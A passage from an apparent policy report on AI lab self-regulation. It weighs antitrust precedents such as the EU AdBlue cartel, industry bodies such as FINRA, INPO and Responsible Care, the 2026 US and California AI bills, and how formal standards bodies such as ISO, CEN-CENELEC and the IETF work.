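The Commission also treated the conduct as a restriction "by object", meaning one so harmful by nature that the Commission did not have to measure its effects. BMW's argument that its tanks stayed large was therefore not a defence to the finding.

Staff who hear a proposal of this kind should object clearly, leave, and ask for the minutes to record both. Under European case law, a company that attends an unlawful discussion generally has to distance itself from it publicly or report it to the authorities, since rivals may take silence as agreement.

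### A common interface and a common ceiling

On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department sent the companies a letter about parts of their cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) gives the department's views and is not a formal decision, but it is unusually practical.

| Cooperation that raised no concern | Main reason |
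|---|---|
| A standard filler neck for AdBlue | Every bottle and pump fits, with no apparent effect on cleaning |
| A shared software platform for dosing | Each company sets the data for its own models |
| Minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company can demand more |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can supply all suitable diesel cars |
| Common warnings to refill the tank | Customers do not choose a car for its warnings |
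| Planning a refill network | Companies share demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| A common position on future laws | It must not be used to coordinate market conduct |

The department also accepted the decision to focus joint development on liquid systems, because each company remained free to develop something else.

The filler neck is a common interface, which fixes how one product connects to another and leaves each company free to build a better system behind it. The understanding not to clean emissions beyond the legal minimum was a common ceiling on performance, because it discouraged companies from using an ability they already had. Reviewers of any draft can usefully ask whether a company that follows it can still outdo its rivals on something customers or the public care about.

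Minimum requirements are different again. They are usually safe while companies remain free to exceed them, but companies can turn a minimum into a maximum by agreeing not to exceed it. The European car makers did this with the legal limit on emissions. In a later British case, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* records a 2025 decision against car makers, some of which had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required.

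A common form for reporting incidents at AI labs resembles the car makers' standard AdBlue filler neck, which the European Commission said raised no competition concerns. A common minimum safety test still lets each lab test more thoroughly. If the labs then agree that none of them will exceed the minimum, they have repeated the European car makers' offence almost exactly, except that the agreement restricts safety testing instead of emissions cleaning. A cap on the size of training runs limits how capable the labs' models can become.

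Pacing rules look less like a limit on how well labs may perform if they set a minimum safety standard for release. Suppose lab A needs 20 days to make a new model pass a safety test, and lab B needs 50. If each may release once its model passes, A goes first and both have a reason to improve their safeguards quickly. If they agree that nobody releases before day 50, A gains nothing from being ready early. The minimum standard still slows both labs if they would otherwise have released immediately. But if the labs chose a test because nobody could pass it for a year, they would be agreeing to a joint delay, and an authority could treat it as one.

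Calling a project technical doesn't settle whether it is lawful, because shared software can serve as a common interface or as a limit on performance, depending on what its users agree it will do. The EU department had no objection to the dosing platform "as such". In 2023, however, South Korea fined four of the German manufacturers 42.3 billion won for colluding over software that reduced the amount of urea injected, according to The Asia Business Daily.

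The American decree barred the companies from presenting a joint position to regulators, while the EU letter lets them prepare a common position on legislation. Because the decree was a remedy for particular defendants, it could forbid conduct that is otherwise lawful, including joint lobbying.

### Holding back a benefit or a hazard

The car makers were accused of holding back technology that would have made the air cleaner, whereas AI labs say they would hold back something dangerous. This difference matters morally, but it is a weaker legal defence than the labs might hope.

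Article 101 lists agreements that "limit or control" technical development among its examples of prohibited agreements, and that wording does not depend on whether the development is desirable. A promise to advance AI capabilities more slowly fits the wording even better than a promise about tank sizes. American law is not much more lenient, since its courts reject the argument that competition itself is dangerous.

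The contrast is also imperfect. Small AdBlue tanks had some public benefit because they made cars lighter, which reduced fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions. The Commission acknowledged this but still found an infringement. A delayed AI model may be useful as well as dangerous, and customers go without its benefits during the delay.

Good intentions and openness offer limited protection against fines. Some of the 2006 emails suggest that the car makers wanted to hide their reasons from American regulators, while the labs' leaders have argued publicly for a slowdown. But BMW says its later talks were not secret and that the Commission confirmed this, and the company was still fined.

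Environmental performance helped to sell cars, as Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion* explains, so competition between car makers could have made the air cleaner. The labs, by contrast, say that competition makes AI more dangerous. If they are right, the car cases are a poor guide to whether a slowdown would be good policy, though still a good guide to the legal risk.

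Companies can make that argument under European law. Article 101(3) permits a restrictive agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions: it improves efficiency or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

In the *CECED* case, which the European Commission published in 2000, washing machine makers with more than 90% of European sales had agreed to stop making or importing their least efficient machines. The Commission allowed the agreement, estimating that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. The makers could still compete on price and brand, and could sell machines as efficient as they liked.

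That agreement set a minimum standard, and its benefits were fairly easy to calculate from electricity use. Labs that refused to release models below a common safety standard could make a similar case, though they would need evidence that the standard reduced accidents or misuse. A cap on capability would be harder to defend. The labs would have to estimate the value of avoiding a disaster that has never happened, and explain why a minimum safety standard or separate decisions by each lab would not be enough. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run for six weeks without other labs makes it harder to argue that separate decisions would not be enough, although it is not evidence that a lab would wait a year on its own.

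## Self-regulation with and without penalties: finance, nuclear power and chemicals

The car makers' talks exposed the companies to fines but could not force any of them to build the tank it had agreed to. Some industries have joint bodies that can enforce their members' commitments. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model cited for SAFA, can fine American stockbrokers and put them out of business because federal law requires them to belong to it. The American nuclear industry's institute has no such legal power and relies on chief executives, an insurer and a strict public regulator. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no real penalties in its early years, and its members cut pollution more slowly than other chemical firms.

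### FINRA and the statute behind it

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and a 1938 amendment, the Maloney Act, which let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their members. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must now join such an association, in practice FINRA.

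Membership became compulsory only in 1983. Before that, the 1938 law gave firms a strong reason to join by letting members refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. AI labs could try something similar, for instance by agreeing not to sell model access to developers outside SAFA, but without a statute, such an agreement would look a lot like an illegal boycott.

FINRA's powers follow one another in a fixed order:

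1. FINRA drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which invites public comment and must approve most important rules before they take effect.
2. Examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Firms and their employees must hand over records and answer questions.
3. If a firm has broken a rule, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. It can also bar individuals from the industry.
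4. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine FINRA had imposed up to then, and also ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory body it supervises (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC can review the decision. A private AI body that could block a model from the market would likely face the same objection.

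Penalties have not rid the industry of misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those dismissed found work in the industry again within a year. These figures don't measure how much more misconduct there would be without FINRA. The researchers could calculate them only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which makes FINRA easier to evaluate than the nuclear institute.

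A voluntary AI body would lack most of FINRA's powers, or would have to get weaker versions from contracts.

| Power | FINRA | A voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies join | Federal law requires it | None |
| Write binding rules | Yes, with SEC approval | Only for labs that sign a contract |
| Demand records | Refusal can end a career | Only what the contract promises |
| Impose fines | Yes, subject to appeal | Agreed payments, which courts may not enforce if they far exceed the likely harm |
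| Keep a company out of the market | An expelled broker cannot deal with the public | An expelled lab can keep selling |
| Act without antitrust risk | Considerable protection, because the SEC supervises it | No special protection |

FINRA's power over individuals could matter as much to lab staff as its power over firms. Thomas proposes that each AI developer designate safety officers, who would form a standing committee across companies that could communicate directly with the regulator's board. This committee would be modelled on a technical committee at the body that sets reliability rules for the North American power grid. Officers who sign off on safety evaluations might need a licence.

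Such a committee would look much like the 2026 working group, except that its members could lose their licences. An officer under pressure to approve a rushed evaluation could reply that signing would put their licence at risk. The members still could not decide when a training run starts.

### The nuclear institute and its chief executives

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company operating a commercial reactor in the United States joined, because they feared that another accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

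About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants visits each plant for roughly two weeks. They watch operators work, look at maintenance and training, and compare what they see with standards that go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO keeps the ratings confidential, partly so that plant staff will be candid. A federal appeals court helped protect that candor in 1992 by letting the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold from the public incident reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. The drawback is that people who live near a plant cannot find out how it scored.

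Utility chief executives see one another's ratings, and they care about one another's opinions. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each company's score, by name, so those whose plants were near the bottom found out in front of their peers.

Executive involvement mattered because a plant's engineers could not fix many of the problems that inspectors found. Better training costs money, and a long repair loses revenue while the reactor is off. INPO therefore took its findings to the chief executive, who could approve the training and the repair. Chief executives also sat on INPO's board, so they could not easily dismiss its standards as somebody else's idea.

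But a chief executive can ignore a private report. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. It is hard to know whether the assessment would have had that effect without the shutdown. The commission's power to close a plant also made INPO's advice more valuable to other plant owners, because following it helped them avoid the commission's attention.

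INPO cannot fine utilities, but their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A bad inspection can therefore cost a company money even if nobody outside the industry hears about it.

Over the following decades, American reactors' average output rose from less than 60% of their maximum in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s, and unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but its effect is hard to measure because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules after the same accident. INPO also missed serious problems. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, neither its visits nor the commission's inspections caught the acid corrosion that, by March 2002, had eaten through the reactor lid down to a thin steel lining.

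AI labs could copy the meeting of chief executives fairly easily. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and could in principle rate their safeguards on a common scale and present the results to both companies' leaders together. Staff at the labs could design the scale but cannot make their chief executives attend.

Peer pressure might work less well in AI. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so one company lost nothing by lending engineers to another. AI labs compete for the same customers and researchers, so a lab's chief executive may be pleased that a rival has scored badly and may want to use the score against it.

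### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, emergency planning and the safe transport of chemicals.

The association made participation a condition of membership, but for more than a decade it mostly relied on companies' self-assessments, which no outsider had to verify. It was not known to have expelled any member for poor performance. A company that disliked the codes could also leave the association and keep selling chemicals.

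#### King and Lenox's comparison

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 1,500 chemical firms with some 3,600 plants. Only a minority of the firms were members, so they could compare members with firms that had made no such promises.

They measured the toxic chemicals each plant released, based on its reports to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant's total with the total they would expect for its size and industry. A large paint factory could therefore score better than a small one that released less.

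Releases fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme started. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because some firms will take the reputational benefit of membership without doing the work.

Firms chose whether to join, so something else about the members could explain part of the gap. Firms also reported their own releases. The programme may have spread cleaner methods to non-members, which this kind of comparison would not show. The study did not measure accidents, which were the reason for starting the programme.

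#### Later findings

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using a different method to account for firms' choice to join. They estimated that plants owned by members released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have outside the programme. For comparison, releases across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year.

A companion study of accidents over the same period found that membership reduced them by about three a year per 100 plants, or 69%. The programme, which had no outside inspection, seems to have made plants safer without reducing ordinary pollution.

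A likely explanation is that accidents are public and hurt the whole industry. Michael Barnett and Andrew King reported in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after Responsible Care began. Members had a common interest in preventing explosions, but much less interest in whether another member released slightly more solvent than it should.

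This distinction also applies to AI. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 damages confidence in every lab, so the labs have good reason to help one another prevent the next. A lab that quietly cuts a 14-day waiting period to ten days is more like the plant releasing extra solvent, because rivals may never find out and the public probably won't care. The chemical industry's record suggests that a voluntary body would be better at preventing visible incidents than at controlling pace.

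During the 2000s, the association began requiring members to be certified by outside auditors. Martina Vidovic, Magali Delmas and Neha Khanna later found no clear evidence that this requirement made members reduce pollution more than non-members. One possible reason is that the auditors certify a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting targets and correcting mistakes, and a company can have these procedures without ambitious targets.

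SAFA's planned criteria for auditors could have the same weakness, as the Frontier Model Forum's membership rule on safety reviews already does.

Penalties may also affect who joins. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four industry programmes in 2003 and found that Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms, while the forestry programme, whose association did expel members, attracted cleaner ones. Four programmes are too few to establish a pattern, but the result makes sense, since companies with poor reputations benefit most from a membership they cannot lose.

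### What made members comply

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Compulsory by law | Voluntary, but the mutual insurer requires it | Condition of joining the trade association |
| Inspection | FINRA examiners | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Mostly self-assessment |
| Penalty | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums | Almost none |
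| State backing | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | A separate regulator can close plants | General environmental law only |
| Exposure to another firm's accident | Moderate | Very high | High for accidents, low for routine pollution |

Shared exposure explains why companies set up these bodies better than it explains why they obey them. Suppose 50 companies each run one plant, and a serious accident at any plant costs every company $100 million. One company can spend $3 million to lower its own chance of an accident by one percentage point. This would save it only $1 million on average, so it will not spend the money. But it would save the 50 companies $50 million in total, so the other 49 want to make it spend. A body with inspectors and penalties lets them do that.

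In the nuclear industry, the Price-Anderson Act makes part of this exposure explicit. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor since 2024. A similar pool for frontier labs would give each one a direct financial reason to want the others inspected. Congress would have to create it, because no lab is likely to volunteer to pay for its rivals' accidents.

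Of the three, INPO is the most encouraging precedent for a private AI body, since it established inspections and a form of penalty without compulsory membership. But a licensing authority already oversaw its members when it began. American AI labs have no equivalent yet, so whether a private body could achieve the same for AI depends largely on whether lawmakers create one.

### Whether the 2026 bills would give a standards body legal force

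Thomas argues that a self-regulatory body for AI needs a statute to make membership compulsory and its rules binding, and to exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. Congress has used this model for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing as well as for securities, so the SEC's authority is less exceptional than Kahn suggested. The leading AI bills of 2026 would give power to government officials and outside verifiers rather than to a self-regulatory body.

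#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

| Developer | Main duties in the July version |
|---|---|
| Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
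| Large (revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending) | Publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large (revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending) | Retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

An under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, Daniel King likes this approach because it avoids writing technical standards into law while the science is still changing. Fathom, a group that also sponsored California's bill on AI verifiers, adds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

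Competition between verifiers is risky because a lab that hires its own can look for a lenient one. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. These reports would help lawmakers notice the problem but would not stop a lab from choosing the verifier it liked best.

This bill could indirectly give SAFA's standards legal force in two ways. The under secretary could copy them into the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, or a lab could write them into its own framework, which it would then have to obey. The frameworks must cover decisions about internal use, so they could include a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to help with research. Staff could draft the wording, the company would adopt it in its framework, and federal and state attorneys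 general could enforce it. The lab could presumably revise the framework later, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment.

The penalty for breaking a framework would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A company with revenue of $5 billion a year takes in nearly $14 million a day, so the maximum for one violation would be about 7% of its daily revenue. A lab that ignored a 14-day wait might owe $14 million. That would not deter a lab that expected to gain $50 million by starting two weeks early, even if it was certain of being caught.

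The emergency powers are much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. These powers would let the government stop one dangerous model but would not set a general pace for the industry.

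Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November, but not yet the full text, Targeted News Service reported. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two main changes, neither of which creates a self-regulatory body. The new version adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, which makes the bill more relevant to pacing. It also sets a federal floor, which would ordinarily let states go further, whereas the July version would have stopped them from adding their own rules on frontier audits and incident reports.

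If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills sent out of committee had reached the House floor.

#### California

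California has moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered people may audit companies' compliance with state law.

Under the July draft of SB 813, a state commission would evaluate the work of existing standards organisations, and independent experts could submit advanced safety standards for its approval. Two of the commission's seven members would come from business. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) notes that the draft created no liability solely for missing a standard. If the commission adopted a SAFA text on those terms, the text would have official recognition but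 carry no penalty for failing to meet it.

Recommendations that Newsom released in November go much further. Under *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement. The cap would be the closest thing in any of these proposals to a legally enforceable limit on pace.

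These are still recommendations. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on them from January. By early December, the attorney general and a state senator had also introduced a bill with "speed limits" for AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. If California sets its own standards, SAFA could advise the state or help labs comply, but it would not make the rules.

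#### A body with powers borrowed from the executive

Thomas suggests that the president could start without waiting for Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The new body would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy only from companies that followed them.

Losing government contracts would be a real penalty for a lab that sells heavily to the government, but would hardly matter to one that sells mainly to consumers. The president could also withdraw the penalty at any time.

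### Whether industry bodies protect incumbents

The FTC chair's worry that regulation can shield the leading labs from newcomers applies more strongly when the industry writes the rules itself. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2% of revenue for a lab earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it took its present form in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Compliance costs probably contributed to the decline, although mergers and cheap online trading did too.

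Labs can also protect themselves by shaping the law. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. This complaint differs from Gomez's cartel accusation, because weak rules benefit the leading labs by leaving them free to carry on, not by keeping newcomers out.

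Thomas replies that good design can limit the problem. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and he wants a similar public majority on the AI body's board. Developers would elect the industry members, so that no company had a guaranteed seat. The government supervisor would decide which companies must join, because incumbents would otherwise set the membership rules to suit themselves. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the body, making it less dependent on any one lab.

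He also expects rivalry to help with enforcement, because each rule burdens some labs more than others and at least one lab will usually want it enforced. This seems right for a rule on testing cyber capabilities, for example, where labs differ, but it is less convincing when all the leading labs would benefit from the same lenient rule.

The proposal still leaves incumbents with considerable influence. A candidate for an independent seat would need the support of majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independents, so the industry could block anyone it disliked. Thomas wants this requirement so that companies will respect the independents. Companies that deploy open models would help pay for the body through the computing charge but have no part in running it.

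A timid board would do less harm if a supervisor could write its own rule when the body failed to act. Thomas includes that power too, with limits on its scope and review by the courts. He notes that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so the power's value would depend on the administration in office. An administration that opposed slowing AI could leave the power unused, and the board's rules on pace would then be only as strict as the industry governors and the independents they had approved wanted.

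## Formal standards bodies: ISO and IEC, the European committees and the Internet Engineering Task Force

Formal standards bodies publish rules on who may take part, how participants reach agreement and how they can appeal decisions. Nobody has announced such rules for SAFA. Formal bodies are slow, and companies are usually free to ignore their standards, but staff can write those standards without a chief executive's approval. The bodies could supply the tests and definitions that a limit on pace would need, but governments or the labs would have to set the limit.

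### How ISO and IEC wrote the AI management standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies, with one member per country. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The project took roughly three years and ended on 18 December 2023, the publication date given in Genorma's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023).

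Such a project starts with a proposal, usually from a national body. Participating members are countries that have agreed to work and vote on the subject, and two-thirds of those that vote must support the proposal. In a large committee like SC 42, at least five participating members must also promise to contribute experts.

The experts write a working draft. They are nominated by national bodies and may work for Google, a university or a consumer group, but under the rules they act in a personal capacity. National delegations take over at the next stage, when the committee sends out a draft and countries comment on it. The committee can circulate further drafts until its members agree on the technical content (ISO, 2020).

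Then all ISO members get 12 weeks to vote and comment. According to ISO, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. The second condition lets countries that did none of the drafting help block the draft. In Britain, anyone with a free account could comment on the draft of 42001 until 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub, a website about AI standards.

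A draft that passes can go straight to publication, but ISO/IEC (2023) first issued a final draft of 42001, which usually means that comments have led to technical changes. Members then had two more months to vote yes or no. The standard came out 50 weeks after the British deadline for comments.

The voting thresholds matter most when a company has a lot at stake. In 2007, ISO and IEC members voted on Microsoft's Office document format. It missed both thresholds, with support from 53% of participating members and 26% of all votes negative. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, had joined the national committee shortly before it voted. The Swedish institute annulled that vote because one participant had voted twice. A revised version of the format passed in 2008 with 75% in favour and 14% against.

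Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the 2008 approval of Office Open XML as a standard, and the management boards of ISO and IEC rejected all four appeals within months. The *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement* (2023), the ISO/IEC rulebook from the same year as the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, allows a national body to appeal against a decision, first within the joint committee and then at the top of ISO and IEC. Companies have no such right, so an AI lab that opposes a decision has to persuade a national body to appeal.

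### What a certificate shows about a model

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, because ISO does not certify companies itself. The body's auditors compare the company's procedures with the standard and normally return every year for the three years that a certificate lasts. They check, for instance, that the company has made someone responsible for AI risks, assesses how its systems could affect people, and corrects the problems it finds.

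A certificate is evidence about how an organisation works. It does not show that a particular model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, because the standard has no pass mark for models. The company also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. A lab could certify the team that sells its models to businesses and leave out the researchers who use unreleased models to build the next generation, even though a limit on self-improvement would most need to cover those researchers' work.

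Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. It later dropped its general commitment to pause and, nine months after that, delayed a training run. Both decisions are compatible with the standard.

ISO and IEC also wrote a standard for the certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, so that certificates from different auditors would be comparable. Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006* lists it as still a draft in October 2024, ten months after 42001 came out. The final version came out in 2025, so the auditors who issued the earliest certificates, including Anthropic's, had only more general rules to follow.

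### How a European standard gains legal effect

Under the EU's AI Act, harmonised standards can have a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. European bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act, which is called a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities then have to prove that the company does not comply.

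The Act generally treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. Article 17 requires a company that sells such software to have a quality management system, but describes that system only in outline. A harmonised standard spares the company from having to work out what would satisfy a regulator. The company can follow the standard, and a regulator who disagrees has to show what is wrong. The company can also ignore the standard and prove that it complies in some other way.

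*Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that a standard covers. Regulators therefore need not presume that a company's software is accurate just because the company has a good quality management system.

The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers these quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission then reviewed it against the Act, and its decision to list the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

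The Commission wanted a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the Act's. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office had found the mismatch by May 2024. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly while pursuing its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people from the result. CEN and CENELEC have since adopted 42001 as a European standard (the Slovenian edition is listed in iTeh Standards, *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, 2026), but it is still not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

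### Why the European standards were late

JTC 21, the joint AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is responsible for drafting the standards. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) records most of these dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI, due in April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission extended the missed deadline to August 2025 |
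| October 2025 | With that deadline also missed, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures and aimed for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, and the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 gained legal effect, with the other requested standards still in development |

Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, a tight timetable, limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. The timing of the request probably added to the delay. The Act did not appear in its final form until July 2024, so JTC 21 spent the first 14 months writing standards for a law that could still change.

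CEN and CENELEC responded on 30 September 2025, when their technical board postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a trade union publication. Two weeks later they asked JTC 21 to hand its six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the wider working groups would still see each draft and the public could still comment. But if the public enquiry went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version of the standard.

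This is close to putting an informal working group inside a formal body. It probably saves months, and outsiders can still comment. But if someone finds a mistake during the enquiry, the flawed version may gain legal effect before it is corrected.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards as one cause of a heavier burden on companies than lawmakers had expected. The EU postponed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies in the first group gained 16 months without those duties partly because a committee had not finished its work. A pacing law that could not start without a technical standard would have the same weakness, and labs that disliked the law would have a reason to let the drafting drag on.

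As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself, and these create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A pacing law could include a similar power, so that the regulator's own definition applies if the standards body has not delivered one by a set date.

In late 2026, the Luxembourg government's list at Portail Qualité still included drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. The end-of-2026 target looked unrealistic for at least some of them. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a Commission proposal to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. Even four years is long compared with the gap between the leading American labs, which is usually only months.

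By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini, the models that matter most for pacing. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025 and Meta declined to sign. Following the code can help a company show that it complies, but it does not create a presumption of compliance.

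#### Who gets into the room

Despite its formal procedures, JTC 21's work has not been easy to follow from outside. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub wrote that people used to need access to committee meetings or fragments of their minutes to get a clear picture of the drafts. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The person who complained to her office had also questioned how diverse the committee's experts were.

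Participation is free in many countries but takes a lot of time, which large companies can spare more easily than charities. The EU subsidises some participation. One programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, an average of somewhat under €8,000 each, which would cover travel and a few weeks of work. Outsiders sometimes join early. The consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), although only national bodies vote on the result.

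### The Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical rules for web traffic, email and much else online. It has no members, national or corporate. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list and propose text. Participants act as individuals even if an employer pays for their time, so a Google engineer who supports a draft does not commit Google to using it.

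IETF working groups decide by rough consensus rather than by vote. The chair declares consensus after judging whether the group has dealt with the objections. Pete Resnick explained in a 2014 IETF document that a group can deal with an objection without giving in to it. A hundred opponents who raise no unanswered technical problem need not outweigh five supporters, so filling the room with allies, as Microsoft's partners did in Sweden, is less useful. After the group reaches consensus, the draft goes through a public last call and a review by a steering group. Anyone who thinks a decision was wrong or unfair can appeal.

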